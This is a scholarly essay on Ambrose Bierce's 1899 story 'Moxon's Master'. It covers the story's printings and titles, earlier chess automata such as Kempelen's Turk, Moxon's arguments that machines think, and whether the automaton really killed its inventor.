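# Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899): plot, publication and text

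## From "A Night at Moxon's" to "Moxon's Master": publication and text

"Moxon's Master" is a short story by the American writer Ambrose Bierce about an inventor who builds a chess-playing machine that apparently kills him. It first appeared in the San Francisco Examiner on 16 April 1899 as "A Night at Moxon's", and it took its present title in Bierce's collected works in 1910.

The unnamed narrator spends a stormy evening with Moxon, who insists that machines think and breaks off to deal with a disturbance in his machine-shop, the closed workshop next to the sitting room. The narrator leaves unconvinced, changes his mind on the walk home through the rain, and turns back. In the machine-shop he finds Moxon playing chess with a squat figure in a crimson fez, which he gradually recognises as an automaton. Moxon checkmates the automaton, and it lunges across the table and seizes him by the throat.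 In a blinding flash, the narrator sees the two of them on the floor before he loses consciousness. Three days later, Moxon's workman Haley tells the narrator in hospital that the house has burned and Moxon is dead. The narrator replies that he saw the automaton murder its inventor, but, telling the story many years later, he says he would now answer less confidently.

In April 1899 Bierce was fifty-six, a columnist on William Randolph Hearst's Examiner and a writer of war and horror tales, the most famous of which is "An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge" (1890). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bierce, Ambrose* traces much about him to his four years serving in the American Civil War. It counts "Moxon's Master" as his best-known piece of science fiction, a genre that made up only a small part of his work.

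### Chess automata before 1899

Many readers of the Examiner would have taken a chess-playing automaton for a fraud, because the famous ones were frauds. The model for all of them was the Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in Vienna in 1770. It was a life-size wooden figure in Ottoman dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. According to a Library of America note on Bierce's story, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors and compartments before each performance so that the audience could inspect the works. A chess master of ordinary size was hidden inside. Sliding panels and a rolling chair let him shift out of sight as the doors opened. Magnets in the chessmen showed him from below which piece had moved, and he moved the figure's arm with a pantograph, a linkage that copied the motion of his own arm. Much of the visible machinery served only to distract the eye or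 make the noises that people expected of a machine.

Kempelen died in 1804, and the showman Johann Mälzel toured the Turk through Europe and then the United States. Many spectators suspected a trick, but the public had no full explanation for nearly eighty years. Fire destroyed the machine in Philadelphia in 1854, and a few years later Silas Weir Mitchell, whose father had been its last owner, published an account of how it worked.

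Edgar Allan Poe had concluded long before that a man was hidden in the Turk. He saw it in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835, and in "Maelzel's Chess-Player" (1836) he tried to prove this from observation alone. He was right, although he got much of the mechanism wrong. One of his arguments bears directly on Bierce's plot. The Turk sometimes lost, and Poe held that if it were "a pure machine" then "it would always win". He reasoned that an inventor who has found the principle by which a machine can win one game need only extend it to win them all, so a machine that loses must have a fallible human being inside.

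Poe reached a true conclusion by a bad argument, since a machine can follow its rules perfectly and still lose because the rules are poor. Library of America fairly criticizes him for being overconfident that logical machinery is invincible. But Poe was famous and his argument was well known, and Moxon's automaton fails his test by losing. A reader who remembered the essay had a reason to suspect a hidden player before the violence began.

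Other details of the scene recall the Turk too. Poe describes how the figure rapped on its box when an opponent made a false move, and he based one of his proofs on its playing with its left arm. Bierce's figure sits on what seems to be a box, dips its head when it apparently gives check and strikes the table with a clenched hand, but it plays right-handed, with its left forearm in its lap. Bierce may have had Poe's essay in mind and reversed the arms on purpose, but that is a guess. The fez is a surer link, since an automaton in Turkish headgear at a chessboard would almost certainly have suggested Kempelen's. The narrator at first wonders whether all Moxon's talk was "only a trick" to heighten the device's effect on someone ignorant of its secret.

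Sham automata, supposed automata that a person secretly works, remained on show after the Turk was gone. Charles Hooper, an English cabinetmaker, built Ajeeb, another figure in Eastern costume, which went on show in London in the 1860s. By the mid-1880s it was at the Eden Musée, a wax museum in New York, where it was still playing visitors in 1899. The American champion Harry Nelson Pillsbury was among the people who worked it from inside. Mephisto, a devil that Charles Godfrey Gümpel unveiled in London in 1878, had nobody inside. The master Isidor Gunsberg usually directed its play from another room by an electrical connection, so an empty cabinet did not rule out a human player elsewhere in the building.

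The English mathematician Charles Babbage also considered the idea of a chess machine seriously. He played the Turk and lost both games, and though he felt sure it was a hoax, he began to wonder whether a real one might be possible. Soon afterwards he published the first designs for his Difference Engine, a machine for automatic calculation. His autobiography of 1864 predicted game-playing machinery, and late in life he sketched an automaton for tic-tac-toe. But when Bierce's story appeared in 1899, machines that could play a whole game of chess, or get angry at losing one, existed only in showmen's acts and in speculation. The first genuine chess machine, built by the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo, dates from about 1912 and could play only one simple ending, king and rook against king.

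### The printings and their dates

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Ambrose Bierce* both date the first printing to 16 April 1899, a Sunday, the day Bierce's regular column ran. The original title, "A Night at Moxon's", refers to an evening and a house. The later title, "Moxon's Master", raises the question of who or what Moxon's master was, which the original title didn't raise for newspaper readers.

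The new title came with the Collected Works, twelve volumes that the Neale Publishing Company of New York issued between 1909 and 1912. Volume III is an enlarged *Can Such Things Be?*, a collection of mostly ghost stories and other supernatural tales. It has 427 pages and forty-two pieces, and "Moxon's Master" is the sixth, between "A Diagnosis of Death" and "A Tough Tussle". Open Library's catalogue record for a later reprint, *The Collected Works of Ambrose Bierce* (1966), also lists the Neale copies of the volume, all dated 1910.

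Two wrong dates for the story circulate, and 1893 is the easier to refute. That year the Cassell Publishing Company published Bierce's first *Can Such Things Be?*, a smaller book of 320 pages with different contents. Someone who finds the story in a volume of that name and looks up when the title first appeared will arrive at 1893, six years before the story was in print. A blurb on the site of the online bookseller Buscalibre contains this mistake.

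The other wrong date, 1909, has more support. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives it for Volume III, while correctly dating the story to 1899. The Collected Works did begin in 1909, and the 1918 Boni & Liveright reprint of *Can Such Things Be?* carries the line "Copyright, 1909, by The Neale Publishing Company" in its title matter. A bibliographic listing for the 1910 *Can Such Things Be?* notes that the reference books of Everett F. Bleiler, a bibliographer of fantastic fiction, also say 1909, and suggests that he may have taken the copyright date for the publication date. According to the same listing, the earliest copy in WorldCat, the international library catalogue, is from 1910. The listing's explanation is probably right, and 1910 is the date to use for the book.

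Boni & Liveright's 1918 reprint was followed by one from Albert & Charles Boni in 1924 and another from the Gordian Press in 1966. By then anthologists had also taken up the story, at first as a supernatural tale, as in Volume III. J. Walker McSpadden's *Famous Psychic Stories* (1920) placed it with stories by Hawthorne, Poe and M. R. James, among tales of haunted cathedrals and severed hands. It later appeared in science fiction anthologies, including Donald A. Wollheim's *The Pocket Book of Science-Fiction* (1943); Groff Conklin's *Science Fiction Thinking Machines* (1954); Damon Knight's *A Century of Science Fiction* (1962); *Machines That Think* (1984), edited by Isaac Asimov, Martin H. Greenberg and Patricia S. Warrick; and Hank Davis's *If This Goes Wrong...* (2017). Most of these titles would lead a reader to expect a real thinking machine, whereas McSpadden's readers might have expected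 a spirit.

The title "Moxon's Master" is hard to translate because "master" in English can mean an owner, a ruler, a teacher or a superior player, and few languages have one word for all of these. A bibliographic listing for "A Night at Moxon's" includes a German version of 1963 called *Moxons Herr und Meister*, "Moxon's lord and master", and a Dutch one of 1967 called *Moxons leermeester*, "Moxon's teacher". An Italian translation of 1964 reversed the relationship with *La creatura di Moxon*, "Moxon's creature", and a Spanish one of 1966 avoided the problem by calling the story "A Game of Chess". A German version of 1985 is called "Stronger than Moxon", which nearly gives away the ending. The listing also files the 2023 English anthology *Robots Through the Ages* under the story's first title, but does not identify which version of the text the book prints.

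### The 1899 text and the collected text

Most modern reprints use the 1910 collected text rather than the 1899 Examiner text. The title certainly changed between the two, and other changes are likely because Bierce habitually revised his work. Standard Ebooks, a volunteer project that publishes free electronic editions, says in its description of *Can Such Things Be?* that he updated and modified his stories for each new edition, and it follows the 1910 text for that reason. But his habit of revising doesn't show what he changed in this story, or how much.

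The edition to consult is the one the University of Tennessee Press published in 2006. In its account of *The Short Fiction of Ambrose Bierce, Volume III* (2006), the press complains that earlier collections merely reassembled the Collected Works uncritically. The new editors went back to manuscripts and early printings, corrected some of the stories, and arranged all 249 known pieces chronologically. They placed "Moxon's Master" in the section for 1895 to 1904, based on the date of its first printing, but used its later title. The edition also includes a bibliography of each story's appearances in Bierce's lifetime and selected textual variants.

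Open Library's table of contents for *The Short Fiction of Ambrose Bierce, Volume III* (2006) lists an appendix of "Variant Texts" with alternative versions of eleven pieces, including "The Spook House" and "Charles Ashmore's Trail" but not "Moxon's Master". Perhaps the editors found no rewriting extensive enough to need a second complete text. There could still be dozens of smaller changes, and a list of selected variants need not record them all.

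Any differences between the 1899 Examiner text and the 1910 collected text matter most for interpretations that depend on a single phrase. Anyone discussing the story can safely say that a chess automaton appears to kill its inventor. But the narrator's closing admission that he would now answer "less confidently" may have been in the Examiner, or Bierce may have added it for the book eleven years later, when he also changed the title. If he added it, this doubt wasn't part of the original story. Quotations from the collected text are evidence of what Bierce was content to print in 1910, but only a comparison with the newspaper can show whether the same words appeared in 1899.

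The other scholarly edition is Library of America's *The Devil's Dictionary, Tales, & Memoirs* (2011), edited by S. T. Joshi. Its notes identify the philosophical works that Moxon and the narrator quote, and it has made the story easy to find in a carefully edited volume. But most people probably now read the story in free online copies, which have faults.

Near the end of Standard Ebooks' *Moxon's Master*, for example, the narrator wakes in hospital and says that the memory of the night slowly evolved "in my ailing brain recognized in my attendant" the workman Haley. The sentence is ungrammatical, and the obvious fix is to add "I" before "recognized". Project Gutenberg's transcription of the 1918 reprint and the copy at the Library of Short Stories have the same gap.

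The agreement of three copies is some evidence that the printed book has the error, but online texts of old books often descend from a single transcription. If these three do, one typist's slip would account for the error in all of them. The copies do differ in spelling. Standard Ebooks has "today" in the last sentence where the other two have "to-day", and "maneuver" and "someone" where the Library of Short Stories has "manœuvre" and "some one". But these differences look like deliberate modernisation, which an editor can carry out throughout a text without noticing a missing pronoun.

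Alternatively, Neale's compositor may have dropped the word in 1910 and Boni & Liveright reprinted the mistake. The 1918 book has the same number of pages as Neale's, which suggests that it was printed from the original plates and would have reproduced any misprint in them. In the reprint the story begins on page 88 and the next one on page 106, so the sentence should fall on page 104 or 105. The Internet Archive has images of the 1910 volume, and checking those two pages would settle the question. Until then, anyone quoting the sentence would do best to supply the "I" in square brackets.

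## The first conversation: Moxon's argument that machines think

The story opens in the middle of a conversation by the fire. The narrator has asked whether Moxon seriously believes a machine thinks, and Moxon pokes the coals instead of answering. For weeks Moxon has been slow to reply even to trivial questions. The narrator knows Moxon sleeps badly and suspects that too much work in the machine-shop has affected his mind, so he takes Moxon's argument partly as a symptom.

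### Men, plants and crystals

Moxon starts from a popular dictionary, which defines a machine as "any instrument or organization by which power is applied and made effective". He argues that a man fits this definition and thinks ("or thinks he thinks"), so at least one machine thinks. The inference is valid, but it shows only that the definition is broad enough to include something that thinks. Similarly, if a dictionary defined "vehicle" broadly enough to include horses, some vehicles would eat hay, but carts still would not.

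The narrator calls this an evasion. He says that he is using "machine" to mean "something that man has made and controls", not a man. Moxon answers, "When it does not control him", and goes to look out of the window. Moxon has found a fault in the definition, because a locomotive is still a machine when its driver loses control of it. But the runaway locomotive is also still man-made and still isn't thinking, so the narrator could drop the word "controls" and ask his question again.

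Moxon then answers directly that he believes "a machine thinks about the work that it is doing". He has to prove this claim, but most of what he later says to support it is less specific.

When the narrator asks what a machine thinks with, since it has no brain, Moxon asks what a plant thinks with. He describes planting a climbing vine in open soil and setting a stake a yard away. The vine grew towards the stake, but each time it nearly reached it, Moxon moved the stake and the vine changed course. After several attempts the vine gave up, "as if discouraged", and climbed a small tree further away. Moxon also repeats a horticulturist's account of a eucalyptus root that followed an old drain to a gap where a stone wall crossed its path. The root grew along the wall to a hole, went through, came back along the other side and re-entered the drain. Moxon says the behaviour of such plants "proves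 that they think".

If plants did think, the narrator's objection about brains would fail, though it would still not follow that machines think. But the evidence for thinking plants is thin, consisting of one vine in Moxon's own garden and hearsay about a root. A root that grows fastest wherever it meets moisture could follow a damp wall into a drain without any idea of where the drain was. Some tropical climbers grow towards dark shapes, which would be enough to bring a shoot to a post. Moxon's strongest detail is that the vine gave up, which sounds like learning from failure, but a vine may also change direction because of the light or the season.

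Moxon argues from a consistent principle. People judge that animals have minds largely from what they do, and he asks why plants should have to meet a different standard. The usual answer is that moving towards a goal is not enough, and thought also requires some ability to learn or to use the same information for different purposes. Moxon doesn't consider whether his vine could do either.

The narrator reminds Moxon that they were discussing machines, which are made of metal or of wood that is no longer alive, and asks whether minerals think too. Moxon answers with the example of crystals. He says people call it reason when soldiers form hollow squares and instinct when wild geese fly in a V, but have no word for it when atoms in solution arrange themselves into perfect shapes or frozen moisture forms snowflakes. He thinks only "intelligent cooperation" among the parts of a crystal can explain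 its shape.

The narrator has said that he does not explain crystals, which is a better answer than Moxon allows, because lacking an explanation is no reason to accept Moxon's. Similar patterns can also have quite different causes. Soldiers form a square because they have drilled and an officer has given an order, while atoms settle into a lattice because the forces between them make that arrangement stable. Moxon is right that "instinct" often labels a behaviour without explaining it, but this does not support the idea that snowflakes have minds.

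### Matter that absorbs its maker's mind

A noise in the machine-shop calls Moxon away. He returns with a scratched cheek and states the doctrine behind his examples, that "all matter is sentient" and every atom is alive and conscious. This is panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind or feeling. *The Meaning of "Moxon's Master"* (Canty, 1996), a note in *Science-Fiction Studies*, identifies Moxon as a believer in it. Moxon adds that matter absorbs some of the "intelligence and purpose" of the person who shapes it, and absorbs more when the machine and its work are more complex.

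Moxon needs this addition because panpsychism alone would give a sewing machine no more mind than the same weight of scrap iron. Even if every atom in the machine has some slight feeling, it does not follow that the whole machine has thoughts about sewing, just as a roomful of people with headaches does not have a headache of its own. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Absorption would explain why the finished machine has more mind than its raw materials, and why that mind is occupied with the machine's work.

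But Moxon offers no evidence that a machine absorbs its inventor's intelligence. That intelligence does go into the machine in the sense that its parts carry out decisions he made beforehand, but this explains clever behaviour without the machine having to think. To show that a machine had absorbed more than this, Moxon would need to describe one whose behaviour its design could not explain. He may believe he has one in the next room, but he doesn't describe it.

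Bierce also joked about the idea that a mind can pass into a tool. His satirical *The Devil's Dictionary* (Standard Ebooks edition) defines a goose as a bird whose quills absorb its "intellectual energies and emotional character", so that an author who pushes one mechanically across paper produces an accurate record of the goose's thoughts. The entry is a reason not to treat Moxon as Bierce's spokesman, but it doesn't prove that Bierce meant him to look foolish, because a writer can use the same idea for both comedy and horror.

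### Spencer's definition of life

Moxon next cites Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who tried to unite the sciences under a general theory of evolution. As Moxon quotes him, life is "a definite combination of heterogeneous changes, both simultaneous and successive", which take place "in correspondence with external coexistences and sequences". In other words, a living thing undergoes many different kinds of change, some at the same time and some one after another, which fit together in a definite way and match what is happening around it. Moxon argues that a machine at work meets this definition and is therefore alive.

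Even if Moxon is right, he has shown only that machines are alive, not that they think. To conclude that they think, he also needs his claim that everything alive is conscious, which he supports with the examples of the vine and the root.

Moxon also misreads his source, Spencer's *The Principles of Biology* (1910), whose definition of life excludes both the machines and the crystals that Moxon cites. The 1910 edition is a late printing; the first volume came out in instalments in 1863 and 1864, and Spencer revised it in 1898. Spencer reached his definition by asking what digestion and reasoning, two very different processes, share that lifeless things lack. He admitted that a steam-engine comes close to simulating life, but argued that its motions soon repeat in the same order, so they are not varied enough to count as heterogeneous. He named the watch and the steam-engine among the things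 his formula left out, and he excluded the growth of crystals for the same reason.

Moxon also misquotes Spencer's definition, despite boasting that in thirty years he has not thought of a single word that could profitably be changed. The collected text, as Standard Ebooks prints it, has "a definite combination" where Spencer's finished definition has "the definite combination". Spencer had tried "a" first and replaced it, partly because it allowed for other definite combinations of such changes. The looser wording suits Moxon, who needs a machine's activity to count as one of them. Bierce may have made the mistake deliberately, as a joke at Moxon's expense, or he may have quoted from memory. The Examiner may also have printed a different word.

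Moxon would have done better to argue from a chess automaton than from machines in general. A chess-player's moves do not repeat in a fixed cycle as a piston's strokes do, so Spencer's reason for excluding the steam-engine would not apply. Spencer's requirement of correspondence is stricter. He explained it with the storm-glass, an instrument in which crystals form and dissolve with the weather. In the storm-glass, one outside change causes one inside change, and no further change follows. In a living body, the inner change leads to further changes that fit what is about to happen outside. A machine that prepared for its opponent's next move would do something very like this.

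If such a machine met every condition of Spencer's definition of life, a reader could conclude either that it was alive or that the definition was too broad. The reader cannot use the definition to choose between these conclusions, because people test a definition of life against things they already know to be living or lifeless. Most people would reject the definition before they agreed that a mechanical chess-player was alive.

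Spencer himself had become dissatisfied with the definition. Moxon remarks that Spencer "may have altered it afterward, for anything I know", and Spencer had, in a revised edition whose preface he dated August 1898, eight months before the story appeared. In a new chapter, "The Dynamic Element in Life", he conceded that the definition gave only the form of our conception of life. A frog's heart keeps beating outside the frog's body, and a boy in an epileptic fit moves as vigorously as a hawk chasing a pigeon, but neither the heart nor the boy is adjusting to anything outside. Spencer now thought that such cases shared with ordinary life some "principle of activity" that his definition had not mentioned. He asked whether this principle was added to living matter or inherent in it, and found both ideas impossible to conceive. Moxon is sure that all matter is inherently alive, although Spencer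 thought nobody could even picture life as inherent in matter.

The narrator makes a similar criticism by the fire, saying that the definition describes the phenomenon "but gives no hint of its cause". Moxon replies that no definition can do more. He cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who he says regarded a cause as merely what comes before and an effect as merely what comes after. Someone who had only ever seen dogs chasing rabbits, Moxon adds, "would think the rabbit the cause of the dog".

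Library of America traces the allusion to Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), but Mill required more of a cause than that its effect regularly follow it. He defined a cause as the antecedent, or set of antecedents, on which the effect is "invariably and unconditionally consequent". Night has always come before day, he observed, but nobody thinks night causes day, because day follows only if the sun rises, and if the sun stayed up there would be day without any night before it. The rabbit does not meet Mill's definition either, since the dog would exist without a rabbit to chase. Moxon may intend the rabbit as a warning against hasty conclusions, but he leaves out Mill's safeguard against them, the requirement that the effect follow unconditionally.

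The rabbit was one of Bierce's own jokes. He uses the same dog and rabbit in his *Devil's Dictionary* entry for "effect", reproduced in *Ambrose Bierce on Causality* (Berger, 2001), to ridicule the idea that a cause generates its effect. Although Bierce made fun of something like Moxon's theory of absorption, he gave Moxon some of his own wit and at least some of his own scepticism, so Moxon is not simply a crank for readers to laugh at.

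### "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm"

Moxon ends by asking, almost as an afterthought, whether the narrator knows that "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm", but he doesn't explain the idea. The narrator answers "O bother them both!" and goes out into the rain.

On the road the narrator keeps thinking of Moxon's sentence, and he supplies the argument that Moxon left out. If consciousness is the product of rhythm, he reasons, then "all things are conscious, for all have motion, and all motion is rhythmic". The claim that all motion is rhythmic was familiar from Spencer's *First Principles* (1862), which devotes a chapter to it. If that claim is true and everything moves, then everything has rhythm. But this makes everything conscious only if rhythm is sufficient for consciousness, and "the product of rhythm" may mean only that rhythm is necessary for it, as flour is necessary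 for bread but not sufficient.

Mill's stricter idea of a cause would close the gap in the argument. If rhythm were the whole cause of consciousness, so that consciousness followed unconditionally from rhythm alone, then every rhythmic thing would be conscious. Neither man gives any reason to believe that rhythm is the whole cause. Even if every rhythmic thing were conscious, that would include the coals and the poker as well as machines, and it would not show that a machine thinks about its work.

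The narrator notices none of this. He compares himself to Saul of Tarsus, struck by a great light, and quotes the critic George Henry Lewes on "the endless variety and excitement of philosophic thought". He wonders whether Moxon reached the same truth by "the tortuous and uncertain road of observation", and so treats evidence as an inferior method. Earlier he had objected to each of Moxon's points. Now he accepts the idea without hearing any new argument, and he turns back to find the man he calls "my master and guide".

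Repetition has changed the narrator's mind. Moxon's sentence seems deeper to him "at each recurrence", so its rhythm has produced a conviction. Canty compares the sentence to an algorithm running in the narrator's mind, and suggests that by walking back under its influence he confirms Moxon's doctrine with his own behaviour. The observation about repetition is good, but the conclusion goes too far. The narrator's obedience to a repeated phrase shows that people can behave like machines, but it doesn't help Moxon show that machines can think like people.

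### Claims of priority

Critics have valued the conversation more for its subject than its logic. Library of America cites S. T. Joshi's judgement that Bierce's story must rank among the first to deal "genuinely" with artificial intelligence. It also quotes the anthology *War with the Robots*, which finds Bierce's originality in his grasp of the "radical philosophical implications" of a machine with intelligence, rather than in the chess machine.

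Joshi's claim is reasonable if "genuinely" is read strictly. Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855) had already told of an inventor killed by his own automaton, but that automaton strikes him while carrying out its task of ringing a bell, and nobody in the tale argues that it thinks. The anthologists' claim needs more qualification. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a long mock treatise on whether machines might become conscious, and it too appeals to the apparent cunning of plants. Bierce came late to the philosophical question and borrowed much of Moxon's case from Spencer and Mill. Less commonly, he gave the argument to an inventor who seems to have a machine in the next room that could test it.

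## The return to the workshop: the game, the killing and the narrator's account

The narrator first hears something in the machine-shop next door while Moxon is talking about crystals. It is a thumping, like someone pounding a table with an open hand. Moxon, visibly agitated, hurries in. The narrator listens, though he insists not at the keyhole, and makes out a scuffle, hard breathing and a hoarse whisper of "Damn you!" The floor shakes. Then the noise stops, and Moxon comes back with four parallel scratches bleeding on his left cheek.

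The scratches are the only part of this that the narrator sees. He doesn't know who whispered, and both the curse and the breathing could have come from Moxon as he wrestled with a machine. The scratches do suggest fingers. An attacker facing Moxon would reach his left cheek most easily with the right hand, and the figure the narrator later sees plays chess with its right hand, although most people would too.

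Moxon explains the incident twice. He first says that a machine in the workshop "lost its temper and cut up rough". Later, when the narrator asks whom he has in the room, he laughs, answers "Nobody" and blames his own folly in leaving a machine running with nothing to act upon. Only the first explanation attributes anger to the machine, but Moxon's beliefs about machines might lead him to see little difference between the two.

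The narrator accepts neither. He suggests trimming the machine's nails, and as he leaves he hopes that it "will have her gloves on" the next time Moxon has to stop it. This taunt, which the narrator calls a "shot", implies that Moxon is hiding a woman. The narrator had actually concluded only that some unfriendly and perhaps malign person was in the room.

When the narrator describes the thumping, he says that Moxon allowed nobody else to enter the machine-shop. Later he mentions one exception, a skilled metalworker named Haley. People knew nothing about Haley except his name and his habit of silence. In *Who Was Really Moxon's Master?* (1988), the critic Franz Rottensteiner noted this inconsistency. Bierce may simply have been careless. But the narrator's first statement keeps Haley out of the reader's mind just when he would be the natural explanation for the noises, and the narrator never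 goes back to consider him.

### The figure at the chessboard

As the narrator walks away through the rain, he sees one lit window behind him, which he knows is in the machine-shop, and supposes that Moxon has gone back to work. After his sudden conversion to Moxon's doctrine of rhythm, he finds himself at the front door again, soaked and too excited to find the bell. He tries the knob, which turns, and goes upstairs to the sitting room, which is dark. He knocks loudly at the machine-shop door, gets no answer, attributes this to the noise of the storm and goes in uninvited.

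Canty finds it strange that both doors are unlocked, but the narrator does not. Moxon may simply not have gone downstairs to lock up after the narrator left the house that evening.

One candle lights the room. Moxon sits facing the door across a small table, deathly pale, staring so hard at his opponent that he doesn't notice the narrator. The narrator sees the opponent, whom he calls "another person", only from behind. He seems to be no more than five feet tall and built like a gorilla, with huge shoulders, a short thick neck and a broad head with tangled black hair under a crimson fez. A crimson tunic hangs down to his seat, which is "apparently a box", and the narrator cannot see his legs. His left forearm seems to lie in his lap, and his right hand, which moves the pieces, looks too long for his body.

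The narrator knows little about chess, but he can tell that the game is nearly over because few pieces are left on the board. Moxon hardly looks at the board and seems to move whichever piece is nearest his hand. His opponent starts each reply just as promptly but makes it with a slow, uniform movement of the arm, which the narrator finds mechanical and "somewhat theatrical". The narrator catches himself shuddering, and adds that he was wet and cold.

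Two or three times the figure nods slightly after moving a piece, and each time Moxon moves his king. A chess-player would take the nod to mean "check". The narrator instead concludes that the man cannot speak, and then suddenly that he is an automaton. He remembers Moxon once saying that he had invented a mechanical chess-player, though the narrator hadn't understood that Moxon had built it.

At this point the narrator has heard no machinery. He has identified the player as a machine from its stiff arm, its silence and a remembered remark, and an actor in costume could have produced the first two. He suspects a trick and, disappointed, is about to leave when the figure shrugs as if irritated, a movement "so entirely human" that it startles him. A moment later the figure strikes the table with its clenched hand, and Moxon pushes back his chair in apparent alarm.

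Moxon then pounces on one of his pieces, cries "checkmate!", gets up quickly and steps behind his chair. The machine has lost the game, which Poe had said a pure machine would never do. The narrator has only Moxon's word for the result, since he couldn't have checked the position. Moxon had already fought something in this room that evening, and he seems to step behind the chair because he expects another fight.

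### The killing

For a moment the automaton sits still. The wind has dropped, thunder is coming closer, and between the peals the narrator hears a low humming that grows steadily louder. It seems to come from the figure's body, and he calls it "unmistakably a whirring of wheels". He compares it to a mechanism running wild after a pawl, the catch that holds a toothed wheel in check, has slipped. The figure begins to tremble, then its head and body shake violently. It springs to its feet and dives across the table with both arms stretched out. Moxon throws himself backwards, but too late. The narrator sees its hands close on Moxon's throat and Moxon's hands grip its wrists.

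Then the table overturns and the candle goes out. In the dark the narrator hears a struggle and the squawking sounds of a man trying to breathe. He has barely taken a step to help when a blinding white light fills the room and he sees the two on the floor. Moxon is underneath, his eyes bulging and his tongue out, with his opponent's hands, which the narrator now calls iron, still at his throat. The narrator sees the opponent's face for the first time. It is painted, with an expression of "tranquil and profound thought", as if solving a chess problem. The narrator remembers nothing after that.

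The narrator saw the lunge and the grip by candlelight, so his case does not depend wholly on this flash. The flash adds the painted face and the iron hands, which bear on what the attacker was. These details make a living face unlikely, though a man could wear a painted mask. If the face was fixed, its calm is no evidence of what was going on inside. The maker of an artificial chess-player would naturally have given it a thoughtful look, which it would have kept whatever its hands were doing.

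The lunge rules out more possible tricks than any other detail in the scene. An operator crouching in the box, like the player hidden in the Turk's cabinet, could not have thrown the figure across the table. Neither could someone pulling levers in another room, unless the figure could also leap by itself. If a person was responsible, he was probably wearing the figure. Its squat, bulky build would suit a man in a heavy casing. The whirring might also fit, because a sham automaton can contain real wheels just to make the right noise.

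If the figure was a real machine, it is still not clear that it committed murder. The shrug and the blow on the table look like growing annoyance, and an attack after a defeat looks like revenge. But the narrator's comparison with a slipped pawl suggests a breakdown, in which case the machine killed Moxon by accident. A breakdown does not explain very well how its hands reached his throat. On the other hand, Moxon first blamed the scratches on a lost temper and then on a machine with nothing to act upon, and checkmate also leaves a chess machine with nothing to act upon.

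The narrator does not see Moxon die either. He sees him being strangled, and a few more moments of it might have killed him, but the flash that lit the scene may also have been the lightning that set the house on fire. The narrator never calls it lightning, and Canty rightly describes it as "of unspecified origin", but lightning is by far the most likely cause because the thunder is getting closer and louder.

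### Haley in the hospital

The narrator wakes in hospital three days later, and as his memory slowly returns he recognises the man attending him as Haley. Haley is his only source for what happened in the missing days. Canty describes Haley as having a "haggard look", but in the story Haley comes over smiling, and the narrator remarks on how affable he is when breaking terrible news to a sick man.

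Haley says that the narrator was "carried unconscious from a burning house", that nobody knows how he came to be there, and that he may have some explaining to do. He calls the origin of the fire "a bit mysterious" but thinks lightning struck the house. He says that "what was left of" Moxon was buried the day before. Haley says that he rescued the narrator himself only after the narrator asks who did.

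The narrator thanks Haley and asks whether he also rescued "that charming product of your skill", the automaton that murdered its inventor. Haley looks away for a long time, then turns and asks gravely, "Do you know that?" The narrator says he does, because he saw it done, and the conversation ends there.

Haley does not confirm the killing, although some summaries of the story say he does. He never mentions an automaton or says how Moxon died, and he answers the question about rescuing the machine with another question. Even the suggestion that he helped to build it comes from the narrator. Haley does not object, which could be an admission or only his usual silence.

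Haley's one question can be read in several ways. If the stress falls on "know", he is challenging a sick man to separate what he knows from what he thinks he saw. He sounds more like someone who has just discovered that another person shares his secret if the stress falls on "you". He may also be finding out how much a witness remembers. Library of America suggests that the conversation makes Haley's part in the story, especially in the fire, "intentionally ambiguous".

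Haley probably knows more than he tells. The narrator collapsed in the machine-shop or at its door, so if he lay where he fell, his rescuer must have come close enough to see who or what else was there. Rottensteiner finds it suspicious that Haley does not explain why he was at an isolated house on a stormy night. In the 1988 exchange *More on "Moxon's Master"*, Everett F. Bleiler replied that Haley might have lived next door, but that is hard to reconcile with the narrator's description of the house as isolated. Whether Haley had built a machine that killed his employer or had been inside a sham one, he would have had good reason to say little.

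Rottensteiner argues that only Haley, who may be lying, suggests that lightning struck the house. But the narrator heard thunder approaching and saw the flash before he spoke to Haley. The candle is a weaker explanation for the fire, because the narrator says it went out when it fell.

Rottensteiner points out that the fire also destroyed vital evidence. Little remained to check either man's account against. The fire would have burned away any marks on Moxon's throat, along with any wood, hair and cloth. Iron hands and metal wheels should have left something in the ashes, but the narrator never mentions that he or anyone else looked.

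### How far to trust the narrator

The narrator may be unreliable, and Bierce gives the reader many reasons to doubt his account. He is an older man remembering one night of his youth. He arrived at the machine-shop after an evening of talk about machines that think, so exalted that his feet hardly seemed to touch the ground. He watched the game by the light of one candle, mostly from behind one of the players, and barely understood it. He saw the attacker's face only for an instant. He was then unconscious for three days, and the first person he spoke to afterward was the man with the most to hide.

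Bleiler added that the narrator was drunk. He ruled out a psychotic episode, and thought the effects of drugs such as opium, hashish and nitrous oxide did not match the narrator's behaviour. He believed alcohol explained the young man's loss of restraint, clumsiness and raptures about philosophy. But, as Rottensteiner objected, nobody drinks anything in the story. Sober people are often enthusiastic about new theories, and the narrator says he could not find the doorbell because he was excited. The night was also very dark.

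The narrator's exaltation explains why he walked into a forbidden room, but it matters less after that, because he says the sight of the chess game drove the philosophy from his mind at once. When he decided that the opponent was an automaton, he felt cheated and wanted to go home. A man eager to see a conscious machine would have been more pleased. He is also careful about details. He qualifies his description of the box with "apparently" and that of the long hand with "seemed", and he mentions the cold when he shudders. His descriptions deserve more trust than his conclusions, because within a few minutes he takes the same figure for a man, a mute and a machine.

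By the time the narrator talks to Haley, he has stopped being careful. He has just claimed that an automaton murdered its inventor, and he adds "I saw it done," but he saw only the attack. His claim also requires that no man was inside the machine, that the machine meant to kill, and that Moxon died of the attack. As Bleiler says, the story records speech, small actions and the narrator's state of mind, and leaves the reader to work out the causes.

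The older narrator seems to have noticed the problem. He ends the story by saying that this was many years ago and that, if asked today, he would "answer less confidently". He is referring to Haley's question, so he now doubts whether he *knows* that the automaton murdered Moxon. He doesn't say which part of the claim he doubts, and he doesn't take back anything he has described.

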